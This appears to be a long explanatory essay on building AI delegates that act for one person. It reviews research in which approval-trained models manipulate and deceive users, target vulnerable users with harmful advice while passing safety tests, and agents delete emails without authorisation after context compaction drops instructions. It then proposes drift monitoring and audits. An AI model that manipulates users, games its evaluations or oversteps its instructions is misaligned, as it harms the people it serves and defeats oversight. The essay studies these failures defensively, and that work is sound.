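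The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch, because a considerate travel agent might ask the same question.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and these users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. In its private reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

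Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change in the trained models. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but made the models look better on those tests. The models are now very old and the users were simulated, some designed to be easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

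### Evidence from real users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. They gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Two experiments measured the effects of such agreement. In one, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Some participants got a sycophantic AI and others got one that was more willing to disagree.

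| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other one | Invented quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. These effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so the danger isn't limited to a few gullible people. But participants reported only what they intended to do, right after a short exchange. Both experiments compared one AI with another, so they can't show what people would have thought without any AI.

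In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

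Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Many had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret something.

The same researchers examined over 500,000 user-rated conversations. Risky conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate fell below average when people had acted against their values, which they often regretted, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Relying on approval may therefore reward harms that people don't notice, even though ratings can help detect the ones they do.

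Developers can train with a preference model, which scores possible replies, instead of using raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one on 360 invented prompts. Selecting its highest-scoring replies neither increased nor reduced risky answers by much. That is better than encouraging risky answers, but it gives a delegate's user little protection.

Their scale rates a conversation as severe if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life, but a delegate is meant to take on such decisions. A builder therefore can't judge a delegate by the amount of delegation alone, and also has to check whether the decisions fit the principal's values.

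### Why a delegate has more influence than a chatbot

A chatbot trained on ratings from paid strangers usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. Mara's delegate could learn tricks that work on her, because she is its only judge and it has read her messages. It could learn, for instance, that she agrees to almost anything after a compliment about her prose. Bonagiri and colleagues include vulnerability to persuasion among the traits that a model of a person may capture. Williams and colleagues expect the problems they found to get worse when each user has a separately trained model.

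The delegate also writes as Mara. If it tells a publisher that she has "never been much of a novel person", she may later find the sentence in her sent mail and take it for her own opinion. An argument from a stranger gives her more warning that somebody is trying to persuade her.

The delegate also controls what the person sees. Gwern has a good reason for wanting a guardian angel to screen all incoming messages. His great-aunt received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself with the telephone and had her daughter screen everything. But whoever screens a person's calls also decides which ones that person finds out about.

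Suppose 40 job offers arrive, 30 for manuals and 10 for novels. The delegate forwards all the manuals but only two of the novels. Mara accepts half of what she sees in each category, which comes to 15 manuals and one novel. If the delegate then learns from the jobs she accepted, it will mistake the effect of its own filtering for her taste, conclude that she greatly prefers manuals, and forward even fewer novels.

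### Would she accept how the change came about?

A practical test for wrongful influence is whether Mara would accept the change in her preferences if she saw how it came about. Suppose she now prefers manuals because the delegate worked out her hourly earnings and showed them to her. She can see how that changed her mind and be glad to have the information. If the delegate had instead put the fee first in 37 of 40 messages about novels because that order got it higher ratings, she would probably feel manipulated.

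The test allows the delegate to persuade the person, as long as the influence still works when the person can see it. To apply the test, the builder needs a log of what the delegate showed Mara, what it withheld, how it worded each message and what its training rewarded. Separate software should write the log rather than the delegate, because the models in the therapy experiment could explain harmful advice as kindness.

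One weakness of asking someone afterwards is that they have already changed. Bob, once converted, may be grateful to the AI that converted him. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. It helps to ask Mara beforehand which methods she would accept, and to compare her answer with what she says afterwards.

Harmless influence can also fail the test. Mara might be embarrassed to learn that she began to enjoy poetry because she fancied a poet, but the enjoyment is still her own. People often pick up tastes by accident, so a builder should ask what the delegate did to cause a change rather than require every preference to have an admirable origin.

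Steering is harder to notice when it prevents a change than when it causes one. If the delegate hides every offer that might have interested Mara in theatre, her tastes stay the same and there is no change to investigate. The delegate should therefore show her some of what it withheld as well as an account of what it changed.

### Remedies for the builder

The simplest remedy is to score the delegate by wishes Mara recorded before it acted. Serving her then scores 0.7 and nudging her scores 0.4, so the delegate no longer gains by nudging her. But she would need to update the recorded wishes occasionally, and each update may reflect the delegate's earlier influence. For example, Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories once he had been converted.

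The builder could instead score each policy twice, once by her earlier wishes and once by her present ones, and use the lower score. With the scores in the ParetoUD example, serving her gets 0.6 and nudging her gets 0.4. This rule is less strict than requiring a policy to satisfy every set of wishes she might ever have. It will still hold her back if she has outgrown an old wish, so she needs a way to remove it, preferably after talking to someone other than the delegate.

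A more mathematical approach is to design the learning process so that the delegate gains nothing by biasing what it learns. *Reward function learning*, a post about agents that learn their goals as they act, calls such a process "unriggable". Roughly, the agent's actions may reveal what the person wants, but they can't change what the agent should expect to conclude on average.

Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara prefers novels. A fair question might raise this to 90% or lower it to 10%, with equal probability, so the average stays at 50%. A question worded to make her choose manuals might lower the average to 30%, and a delegate that preferred easy jobs would gain by asking it. *Reward function learning* shows that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every goal it considers possible. But the idea works best when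 there is already a fact to discover. If Mara forms her preference while answering, the delegate can't avoid affecting it.

Builders should also avoid rewarding engagement, meaning the time and attention a user gives the product. Gwern would penalize it, which removes the usual motive for flattery and endless notifications but can introduce another. If the delegate is rewarded for asking fewer questions or predicting Mara more accurately, it gains when she becomes more predictable, and she would be much more predictable if she accepted every manual.

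Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* proposes training recommendation systems for a user's long-term endorsement and considered values instead of short-term engagement. This would penalise clickbait, which people soon regret, but not influence that leaves them permanently content.

Mara can question a decision more easily when the delegate gives a reason she can check, such as "I put this first because it pays $900 more" rather than "I thought you'd like this." But an honest reason for each message can't reveal a pattern across hundreds of them. To find one, the builder can send Mara a random share of offers in the client's own words, with no ranking or comment. If she accepts 50% of the novels offered this way and only 20% of those the delegate introduces, the delegate's presentation is changing her choices. Because she receives few offers, the share would have to be large and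 the test might take a year.

Mara can also let an outside adviser read the log regularly. Her sister might notice that Mara has stopped mentioning novels, and a colleague could tell her whether the delegate's pessimistic account of literary fees is accurate. A second AI can read far more of the log, but Mara shouldn't rely on it alone, because in the booking experiment the model learned a form of persuasion that the checking model missed. An adviser who knew Mara before she had a delegate can better judge whether she has changed. Sharing the log gives up some of her privacy, so she should choose the adviser and decide what they can read.

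### The whispering earring

All these remedies try to stop a delegate from changing Mara's wishes for its own benefit. The most serious objection to such delegates would remain even if the remedies worked. In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012), a magical earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. The advice serves the wearer's happiness rather than some hidden purpose, and nobody has ever regretted following it.

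The earring's first advice to every new wearer is to take it off. If the wearer keeps it on, it initially advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests what to eat for breakfast and when to go to bed, and eventually it directs individual muscle movements. Its wearers become rich and well loved, but when they die, the priests who prepare the bodies find that the parts of the brain responsible for higher thought have wasted away.

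A critic of Gwern's proposal said the guardian angel was the same thing as a whispering earring. The comparison is powerful because the earring would pass most of the tests a builder could set. Its wearers approve of each decision before and after, they get what they want, and nobody deceives them. But they lose the ability to decide, and so they no longer direct their own lives in any sense. Mara's request is an obvious first step in that direction, since she wants help with the decisions that would exercise her judgment.

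One reply is that people often lose skills without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. By that standard, Mara can forget how to format invoices without being disempowered, but losing the ability to work out whether a novel is worth eight months of evenings could disempower her, because that is one of the ways she finds out what she cares about.

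Gwern's design suggests another reply. It leaves the hard questions to the principal, who should get better at deciding with practice. That may well be true of someone who enjoys such questions, but Mara finds them painful and may hand them to the delegate first, keeping the easy ones for herself.

Defenders of delegation can also point to how she decides now. If she wanted some of the jobs she let lapse, she lost them by missing deadlines rather than by choosing to decline. A delegate that sends the acceptance she wanted to send gives her more control over her life. This is the best of the replies, but it applies only when she already has an answer. When she has none, as with the politician's memoir, a delegate that decides for her also removes an occasion for her to form one.

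Nobody yet knows how quickly a person's judgment would weaken. Cheng and colleagues studied single sessions, and Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time, so neither study could track a person's ability to decide over months or years. Until a study does, a cautious builder can have Mara make some decisions unaided. She might answer one offer in ten, and note her reasons, before seeing any recommendation. If her answers become slower, or her reasons shrink to "whatever you think", the delegate should hand more decisions back to her.

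Every few months, the delegate can also show Mara what it has been deciding and ask whether she wants to take back some of its authority. This would improve on the earring, which warns each wearer only once. Someone other than the delegate should word the question, since helping to shape an agent can itself make people trust it too much.

### Leaving a mind alone and helping it grow

Gwern's principles of mental sovereignty and self-actualisation conflict here. He wants the principal to have "freedom from optimization pressure", but a delegate can't help Mara become braver with clients without affecting her.

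A delegate can also steer Mara by preserving her present opinions. If it repeats them in every email and filters out whatever might challenge them, they will become harder to change. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or that person's point of view, which may partly explain why its users were less willing to make peace. If Mara is furious with a client, a delegate that respects her judgment should still tell her that the client's email arrived the day after a funeral.

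The delegate can help Mara judge for herself by giving her a missing fact or another person's view, but it takes that judgment away if it chooses her character for her. Coaching falls between the two, and can be legitimate if she chose the goal, knows the methods and can stop at any time. For example, she might ask for help saying no to clients and agree that the delegate may remind her of past jobs she regretted. The delegate could then use those reminders, but it couldn't decide on its own that she should also be more ambitious.

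A person's goals can change while a delegate is coaching them. Someone who is losing their religious faith may ask in March for help keeping it, then in September for help leaving. The delegate would be working against them if it still followed the March request, but it couldn't help them with doubt if it followed every passing mood. It can show the person both requests, ask what has happened in between, and suggest talking to someone they trust. The delegate's score shouldn't depend on whether the person stays or leaves.

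Forethought describes a modest version of such help, a tool that warns people when they may be about to do something they would seriously regret and helps them think through what they endorse. The tool might show Owen his January message before he places a bet, which would leave the decision with him in a way that holding back the money would not.

Mara's delegate can treat her fear of refusing clients in the same way. Once a week it could leave one refusal for her to write, offer no draft unless she asks, and remind her before the deadline. Sending it gives her some practice. If she hasn't sent it by the deadline, the delegate can send a short refusal they agreed on in advance.

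## Detect drift from the person's considered preferences

A delegate can stop representing Mara even if it never steers her. Drift is a growing gap between what the delegate does and what she would still want after informed, unpressured thought. It can begin when she changes but the record doesn't, when a new base model replaces the old one, when the delegate loses an instruction, when other agents pressure it, or when it learns from its own past decisions. The builder has to find out which of these has happened because the remedies differ. For example, fresh data help if Mara has changed but do harm if most of them came from the delegate.

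### When the person changes and the record does not

Mara used to refuse jobs with evening calls because her daughter was small. Her daughter is now sixteen and Mara would happily take such work, but nobody has told the delegate. It still refuses these jobs with high confidence because its record contains 40 refusals.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes preference drift from missing information. The agent keeps an estimate, M̂, of the person's real preferences, M*. The agent can notice when the estimate is empty and ask, but if M* has changed since the agent last learned about it, the old entry looks exactly like a correct one.

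Current memory systems often miss such changes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested them on preference changes taken from real people's online activity. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, scored 79.9% but used an outdated preference 25.7% of the time. Searching an archive can make this worse. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a user's diet had changed, but a request containing "spicy Sichuan" could bring back an old record with the same words. Builders also cannot rely on the model to guess how someone has developed, since *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) finds digital twins harder to defend when they are used to predict change over time.

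The record should therefore show when a preference has ended. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) recommends marking old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or historical only. In a small test in *HabitusMem* (2026), a memory with explicit fields marked a preference as withdrawn in all ten cases, while a plain-text memory did so in none. The agent reading the memory still didn't always follow it.

The reason stored with a rule can show when the rule may have expired. If the entry reads "no evening calls while my daughter is small", the delegate can work out when to ask again. But it shouldn't drop the rule just because Mara once took an evening call for an old friend. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), file-based memory captured changes better than search-based memory did, but agents still applied preferences in situations where they didn't apply.

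### When a new model takes over

A delegate's answers depend partly on the person's record and partly on the underlying model. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that twins' answers varied less than real people's in 154 of 164 comparisons, and concluded that the base model still strongly influences the answers. If Mara's supplier replaces a cautious model with a bolder one, her delegate may suddenly become bolder even though her record hasn't changed.

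The builder can check this with little effort by running both models on the same 100 past decisions. If they disagree on 12, Mara only has to judge those 12. This won't find mistakes that both models make, but it will show her what the replacement would change.

A new model can also pick up its predecessor's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, gradually drifted from its goal, but the newer models kept to theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several carried on in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 kept to the original goal across all the stock-market tests. The effect was quite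 different in a simulated emergency room, so the same figures shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

Mara's new model should therefore start from her record and instructions. It can consult the old delegate's log for facts, such as which client has paid, but shouldn't treat the log as a pattern to follow.

### When a summary drops an instruction

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears the limit, software usually replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The summary lets the model continue the task, but it may leave out a rule about how to do it.

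After reports of an agent deleting a user's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the problem in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

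*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same jump in violations, from 0% to 30%, in tests of nine rules on seven models. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models often follow without instructions. Nearly all of Mara's limits are specific to her. For example, general training wouldn't teach a model that she doesn't work in August. The tests used very short summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. One model broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with another model's.

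The remedy is to keep the limits in a separate list and add them back after every summary. This cut violations to 0% in Chen's main tests, and a similar method kept over 90% of the instructions in Wang and colleagues' tests. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes that software should never lose a constraint but may summarise or merge preferences. That is risky for a delegate because software may classify "I'd rather not work for gambling firms" as a mere preference, so Mara should choose the list's entries herself.

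An agent can still break a rule on the list. When Wang and colleagues repeated their instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that Mara can't undo, the email software itself should require her approval.

### Long sessions and pressure from other agents

Agents can also drift during a long session even while their instructions remain in view. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that every agent it tested tended to drift more in long tasks and under pressure. It attributed this partly to models copying patterns from the accumulated text. The newer models in Menon and colleagues' study resisted such pressure much better, unless they had inherited drift from another agent.

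An agent's manner is less stable. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long working sessions, mostly in programming, for *ContextEcho*. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then threw the copy away. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might answer "Python". Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift often appeared by the earliest point measured instead of growing steadily, and compaction didn't reliably undo it. A short exchange reminding the model of its role undid the shift on nearly every model tested.

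These questions measured tone, so the results don't show that a delegate would sign different contracts after a long day. But the method suits a delegate well because the builder can use it without disturbing the real negotiation. The builder can copy the delegate mid-negotiation, ask the copy ten standard questions about Mara's limits, and compare its answers with those of a freshly started copy.

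*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a more interactive test that the Stanford class ran a week after its agents learned to vote on shareholder proposals. Each student's agent entered a simulated legislature with 100 tokens. The agents voted on three of the most divisive proposals, made public statements, and could buy and sell votes. Students could read their own agent's reasoning but couldn't intervene.

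One agent voted against its student's preferences every time and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student guessed that she hadn't given it enough personality to defend her position under social pressure. A third agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, which pleased the student. Many agents wasted tokens by paying agents that already agreed with them.

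The agent that got all three votes wrong may not have drifted. In the earlier test, agents matched their students on 62% of votes. If each agent had a 38% chance of getting any vote wrong, it would have a 0.38³, or 5.5%, chance of getting all three wrong, and there would be an 82% chance of this happening to at least one of thirty agents. The change of sides suggests drift more strongly, but the class ran the simulation only once and the student's explanation is a guess.

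The class drew a tentative lesson that makes sense anyway. An agent needs to know how strongly its principal holds a view, as well as what the view is. Otherwise it has no way to tell which points to concede when another agent pushes. Mara's record could include entries like these:

| Preference | How strongly she holds it | What the delegate may do under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Her name on the title page | She would lose the job over it | Refuse, and end the talks if necessary |
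| Four weeks for a short manual | She would trade it for money | Accept three weeks for 20% more |
| Payment by bank transfer | She hardly cares | Give way |

### When the delegate learns from itself

Suppose again that Mara accepts 60% of borderline offers, and that she never changes. A delegate set to a temperature of 0.5 squares her odds, from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, and accepts 69%. If r is the acceptance rate in the record, the delegate's own rate is

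d = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

The builder retrains it regularly on a record in which half the decisions are Mara's and half are the delegate's. The record's new acceptance rate is then

r′ = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × d

| Stage | Acceptance rate in the record | Rate at which the delegate then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 69% |
| After one retraining | 65% | 77% |
| After two | 68% | 82% |
| After three | 71% | 86% |
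| Eventually | 75% | 90% |

The record settles at 75%, the average of 60% and 90%. By then the delegate accepts 90% of borderline offers, and anyone who looked at the record would conclude that Mara had become keener on work.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit on this effect. Suppose each round adds m human decisions and k decisions by the model, and the model's decisions never differ from its training data by more than δ on average. The total distortion is then at most

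((m + k) / m) × δ

When m and k are equal, this limit is twice δ. Mara's delegate adds at most about 15 percentage points to the acceptance rate in the record, so the limit is 30 points. The delegate reaches it when it accepts 90% where she would accept 60%.

The limit loosens as she makes a smaller share of the decisions, and a principal who wants a decisive delegate will make fewer herself. If only one decision in ten were hers, the record would settle at about 96%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that training on a mixture is safe only while the share of model-made data stays below a task-dependent threshold.

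The growth stops if the builder labels every decision with its author and trains the delegate only on Mara's choices. The record then stays at 60% and the delegate at 69% after every retraining. Closing the remaining nine-point gap requires correcting the sharpening itself. If the delegate accepted at the same rate as the record, even a record that mixed its decisions with Mara's would stay at 60% on average. Mara also has to keep making some decisions herself, and the random checks on the delegate's confident decisions can supply some of these.

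An accuracy score may not reveal drift. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, retraining made an image classifier both more accurate and more biased. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained a small language model on its own answers for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became overconfident. Among the fifth of answers it was surest of, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%. A delegate would make those decisions without asking. The researchers traced most of the sharpening to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that discards unlikely words. The sharpening disappeared when they removed both, though they tried this combination only once.

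The delegate's suggestions can enter the record too. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, though 84% were directly based on what the user had said.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents distinguish proposals the user accepted from ones the user ignored. For example, an agent offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version of the conversation the user agrees, and in the other the user moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it only in the first version. Across four models and several kinds of memory, no combination got both versions right more than 23% of the time. With fuller notes of its own proposals, one agent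 acted on ignored ones 53% of the time, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped, but one model still got both versions right only 34% of the time, up from 9%.

Mara's record therefore needs at least four labels: what she chose, what she approved afterwards, what the delegate decided alone, and what it proposed but she never answered. Only what she chose should count fully as evidence of her preferences.

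### When earlier and later selves disagree

If Mara wants something different in September from what she wanted in March, accurate labels can't determine which preference the delegate should follow. It should normally follow the September one, because she now knows what has happened since March and has to live with the result. Schrage warns that an agent fitted to a snapshot of someone can stop them from becoming anyone they had not already committed to being.

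He also offers a way to tell a changed mind from a lapse. When a request contradicts an earlier commitment, the agent asks whether an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed. If Mara says that her daughter's braces are paid for, a constraint has changed and the delegate can update the record. If she says that nothing has changed, she can still go ahead, but the delegate should record an exception rather than a new preference.

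Some commitments are meant to overrule a later wish. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore any order to release him. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is a statement someone writes while well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. Owen could write one for his delegate that forbids bets after nine at night, whatever he says at the time.

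The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

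The wife is much like a delegate holding an old instruction. But the older nobleman is calm and has thought about the question, whereas Owen at eleven at night is in a temporary state that he predicted and planned for. A delegate should enforce commitments against temporary states like Owen's, but not against later convictions like the nobleman's. Anyone who wants to bind their future convictions needs a lawyer and a human trustee who can judge whether the promise still makes sense.

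Parfit also discusses desires that a person has simply lost. Some apply only while the person still has them, as when Mara wants to swim this afternoon only if she still feels like it then. But at twenty-five she may have wanted to translate poetry all her life, whatever she came to feel later. It is hard to believe that this gives her much reason to translate poetry at fifty if she no longer cares about it, so the delegate should treat the old wish as part of her history, not as a current preference. Promises to other people, such as a contract to translate a book, still bind her after she has lost interest.

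A person should write a Ulysses rule, which binds their later choices, while they are calm. The rule should name the situation it covers, apply only to particular actions and have an end date. The person should also be able to cancel it after a delay, such as a day, so that it holds through a bad evening but still lets them change their mind later, when they can review their losses.

The delegate should take more care with grief, illness and anger, because they can distort a person's judgment or inform it. Suppose Mara's father dies and she tells the delegate to cancel everything, because she will never translate another book. The delegate can immediately ask her clients for more time, which she would probably want in any mood. Before ending a two-year contract, it should ask her whether the decision can wait until a date she chooses. If she still wants to stop six months later, the delegate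 should accept that grief has changed what she wants.

Illness often changes a person's circumstances more than their judgment. If treatment leaves Mara with two good hours a day, her wish for less work is well founded and the delegate should act on it. If medication has left her confused, the delegate should postpone whatever it can and contact the person she named for such an emergency. An angry email to a client can wait overnight if she agreed to that rule beforehand, but the delegate shouldn't soften it, because her anger may be justified.

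In all these cases, the delegate mustn't be free to decide that Mara is "not herself" whenever she disagrees with it. It should rely on warning signs she listed in advance, delay rather than refuse, and always tell her what it is holding back.

### Is slow drift good enough?

For Gwern, a guardian angel's drift need only be "slow and subtle enough to not matter too much" within one human lifetime.

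Mara's values will change over forty years, so a delegate that never changed would serve her badly. Her delegate doesn't have to carry every error forward, because the builder can retrain it from the original record. Gwern proposes keeping that record as a log that the system can add to but never alter, which works if the log records who made each decision.

But a lifetime is too long a period to measure drift over. A summary can drop a limit in a single step, and in the calculation above, three monthly retrainings would raise the share of borderline offers the delegate accepts from 69% to 86%. Slow drift also does harm. Suppose Mara disagrees with 10% of her delegate's decisions, and that share rises by half a percentage point a month, reaching 20% after 20 months. At 25 decisions a month, the delegate would have made about 26 more decisions she didn't want than if the share had stayed at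 10%, and one of them might commit her to a five-year exclusive contract.

Subtle drift is also the hardest kind to notice, so its subtlety shouldn't be reassuring. Drift has to be slow enough that little of it builds up between checks that could detect it, and those checks have to come before any commitment Mara can't undo.

### A monitoring routine

A builder could set up these checks for Mara's delegate:

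1. After every summary, software compares the delegate's active limits with the master list and restores any that are missing.
2. During long sessions, software copies the delegate and asks the copy standard questions about her.
3. At regular intervals, Mara audits a random sample of decisions. She sees the facts that the delegate had and gives her own answer before she sees what it did.
4. Before every model change, the builder runs the old and new models on the same past cases.
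5. Before every retraining, the builder compares the acceptance rate in Mara's own decisions with the rate in the delegate's.
6. Twice a year, Mara answers some of her old interview questions again and crosses out whatever no longer applies.

The person should answer before seeing the delegate's decision because approval alone is ambiguous. In Schrage's example, a finance chief changes one of seventeen recommendations, so she defers to the AI about 94% of the time. That could mean that her agent is well tuned or that she has stopped paying attention.

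Audit size matters more than one might expect. Suppose Mara normally disagrees with 10% of her delegate's decisions, partly because her answers vary from day to day, and wants to know whether the true rate has risen to 20%.

| Decisions audited | Disagreements that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 10% | Chance of catching a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 or more | 7% | 57% |
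| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

The smaller audit misses a doubling of the disagreement rate 43% of the time, so one month without an alarm is weak evidence that the delegate hasn't drifted. Repeating the audit every month would detect the doubling within three months 92% of the time. But over a year without drift, monthly audits would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 15% for four quarterly audits of 100 decisions. A sensible compromise is to treat a monthly alarm as a reason to audit another 70 decisions immediately, rather than as proof of drift.

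Mara gets few job offers in a quarter, so most of the sample will be emails, scheduling and small purchases. A random sample could easily miss a change that affects only large contracts. She should review every large contract separately, preferably before the delegate signs it.

When an alarm proves real, the builder can use the disagreements to look for the cause. If they began on the day of a model change, the builder can go back to the old model. If the delegate's decisions in these cases all break the same limit, a summary has probably left that limit out. If Mara's new answers contradict her old ones, she may have changed, and the delegate should ask her about it. If the delegate accepts far more than she does while her own choices have stayed the same, the builder should check whether the delegate's own decisions are in its training data. Until the builder has found the cause, the delegate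 should ask Mara before making the kind of decision they disagree on, and the builder should not retrain it.

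## Test whether the delegate is faithful

Regular audits can show that a delegate has become less faithful only if someone measured its faithfulness at the start. Mara should therefore test hers before it answers a real client. It is easiest to test whether the delegate can predict choices she has already made. It is harder to test whether she would endorse its choices after careful thought, and hardest on questions she has never settled, where she most wants help.

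### Held-out decisions

A held-out decision is a real choice that the builder keeps out of the record. The delegate predicts the choice, and the builder compares the prediction with what the principal did. Mara answered 36 of her 60 offers, so the builder could fit the delegate to the first 24 answers and test it on the last 12. Picking the 12 at random would be riskier, because a later email such as "so glad I turned down the brochure people" could reveal an earlier answer. The builder can't test the delegate on her 24 lapsed offers, because nobody knows the right prediction for them.

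A perfect score is not a sensible target, because people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose Mara sees some offers again two weeks later and gives the same answer to 85% of them. If the delegate matches 68% of her first answers, it has reached 80% of her own consistency (0.68 / 0.85). Researchers call this normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = agreement between delegate and person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

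Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used this kind of benchmark in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. A language model then tried to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire, as each person would. The first version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of about 85%. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* called the answers "85 percent identical", which overstates the match. If people repeat about 80% of their own answers, a normalised score of 85% means that about 68% of the model's answers matched theirs.

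A later revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5:

| Who or what answered | Same answer as the person | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

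The best model scored 92%, but a program that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75%. Both figures are raw scores divided by the person's own consistency (79.5). A more informative measure is how far the model got from the program's raw score (59.3) towards that consistency. The model's raw score was 72.8, so it covered (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, of the distance.

A person's agreement with themselves isn't a strict upper limit on a delegate's accuracy either. In the example of sharpening, a delegate that accepted every borderline offer matched Mara 60% of the time, while she would match her own earlier answers only 52% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 115%. A score above 100% is therefore more likely to indicate sharpening than deep insight.

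### Compare it with a model that knows nothing about her

Another set of twins, built from over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each, shows why the baseline matters. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their average accuracy as 71.7%, or 87.7% of the human retest benchmark. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, news and hiring by algorithm, and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes.

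The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%.

| What answered | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Model with all of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

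A model given more than 500 of a person's answers was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than one given no information about them, and 0.2 points more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts. The 0.2-point difference could be due to chance.

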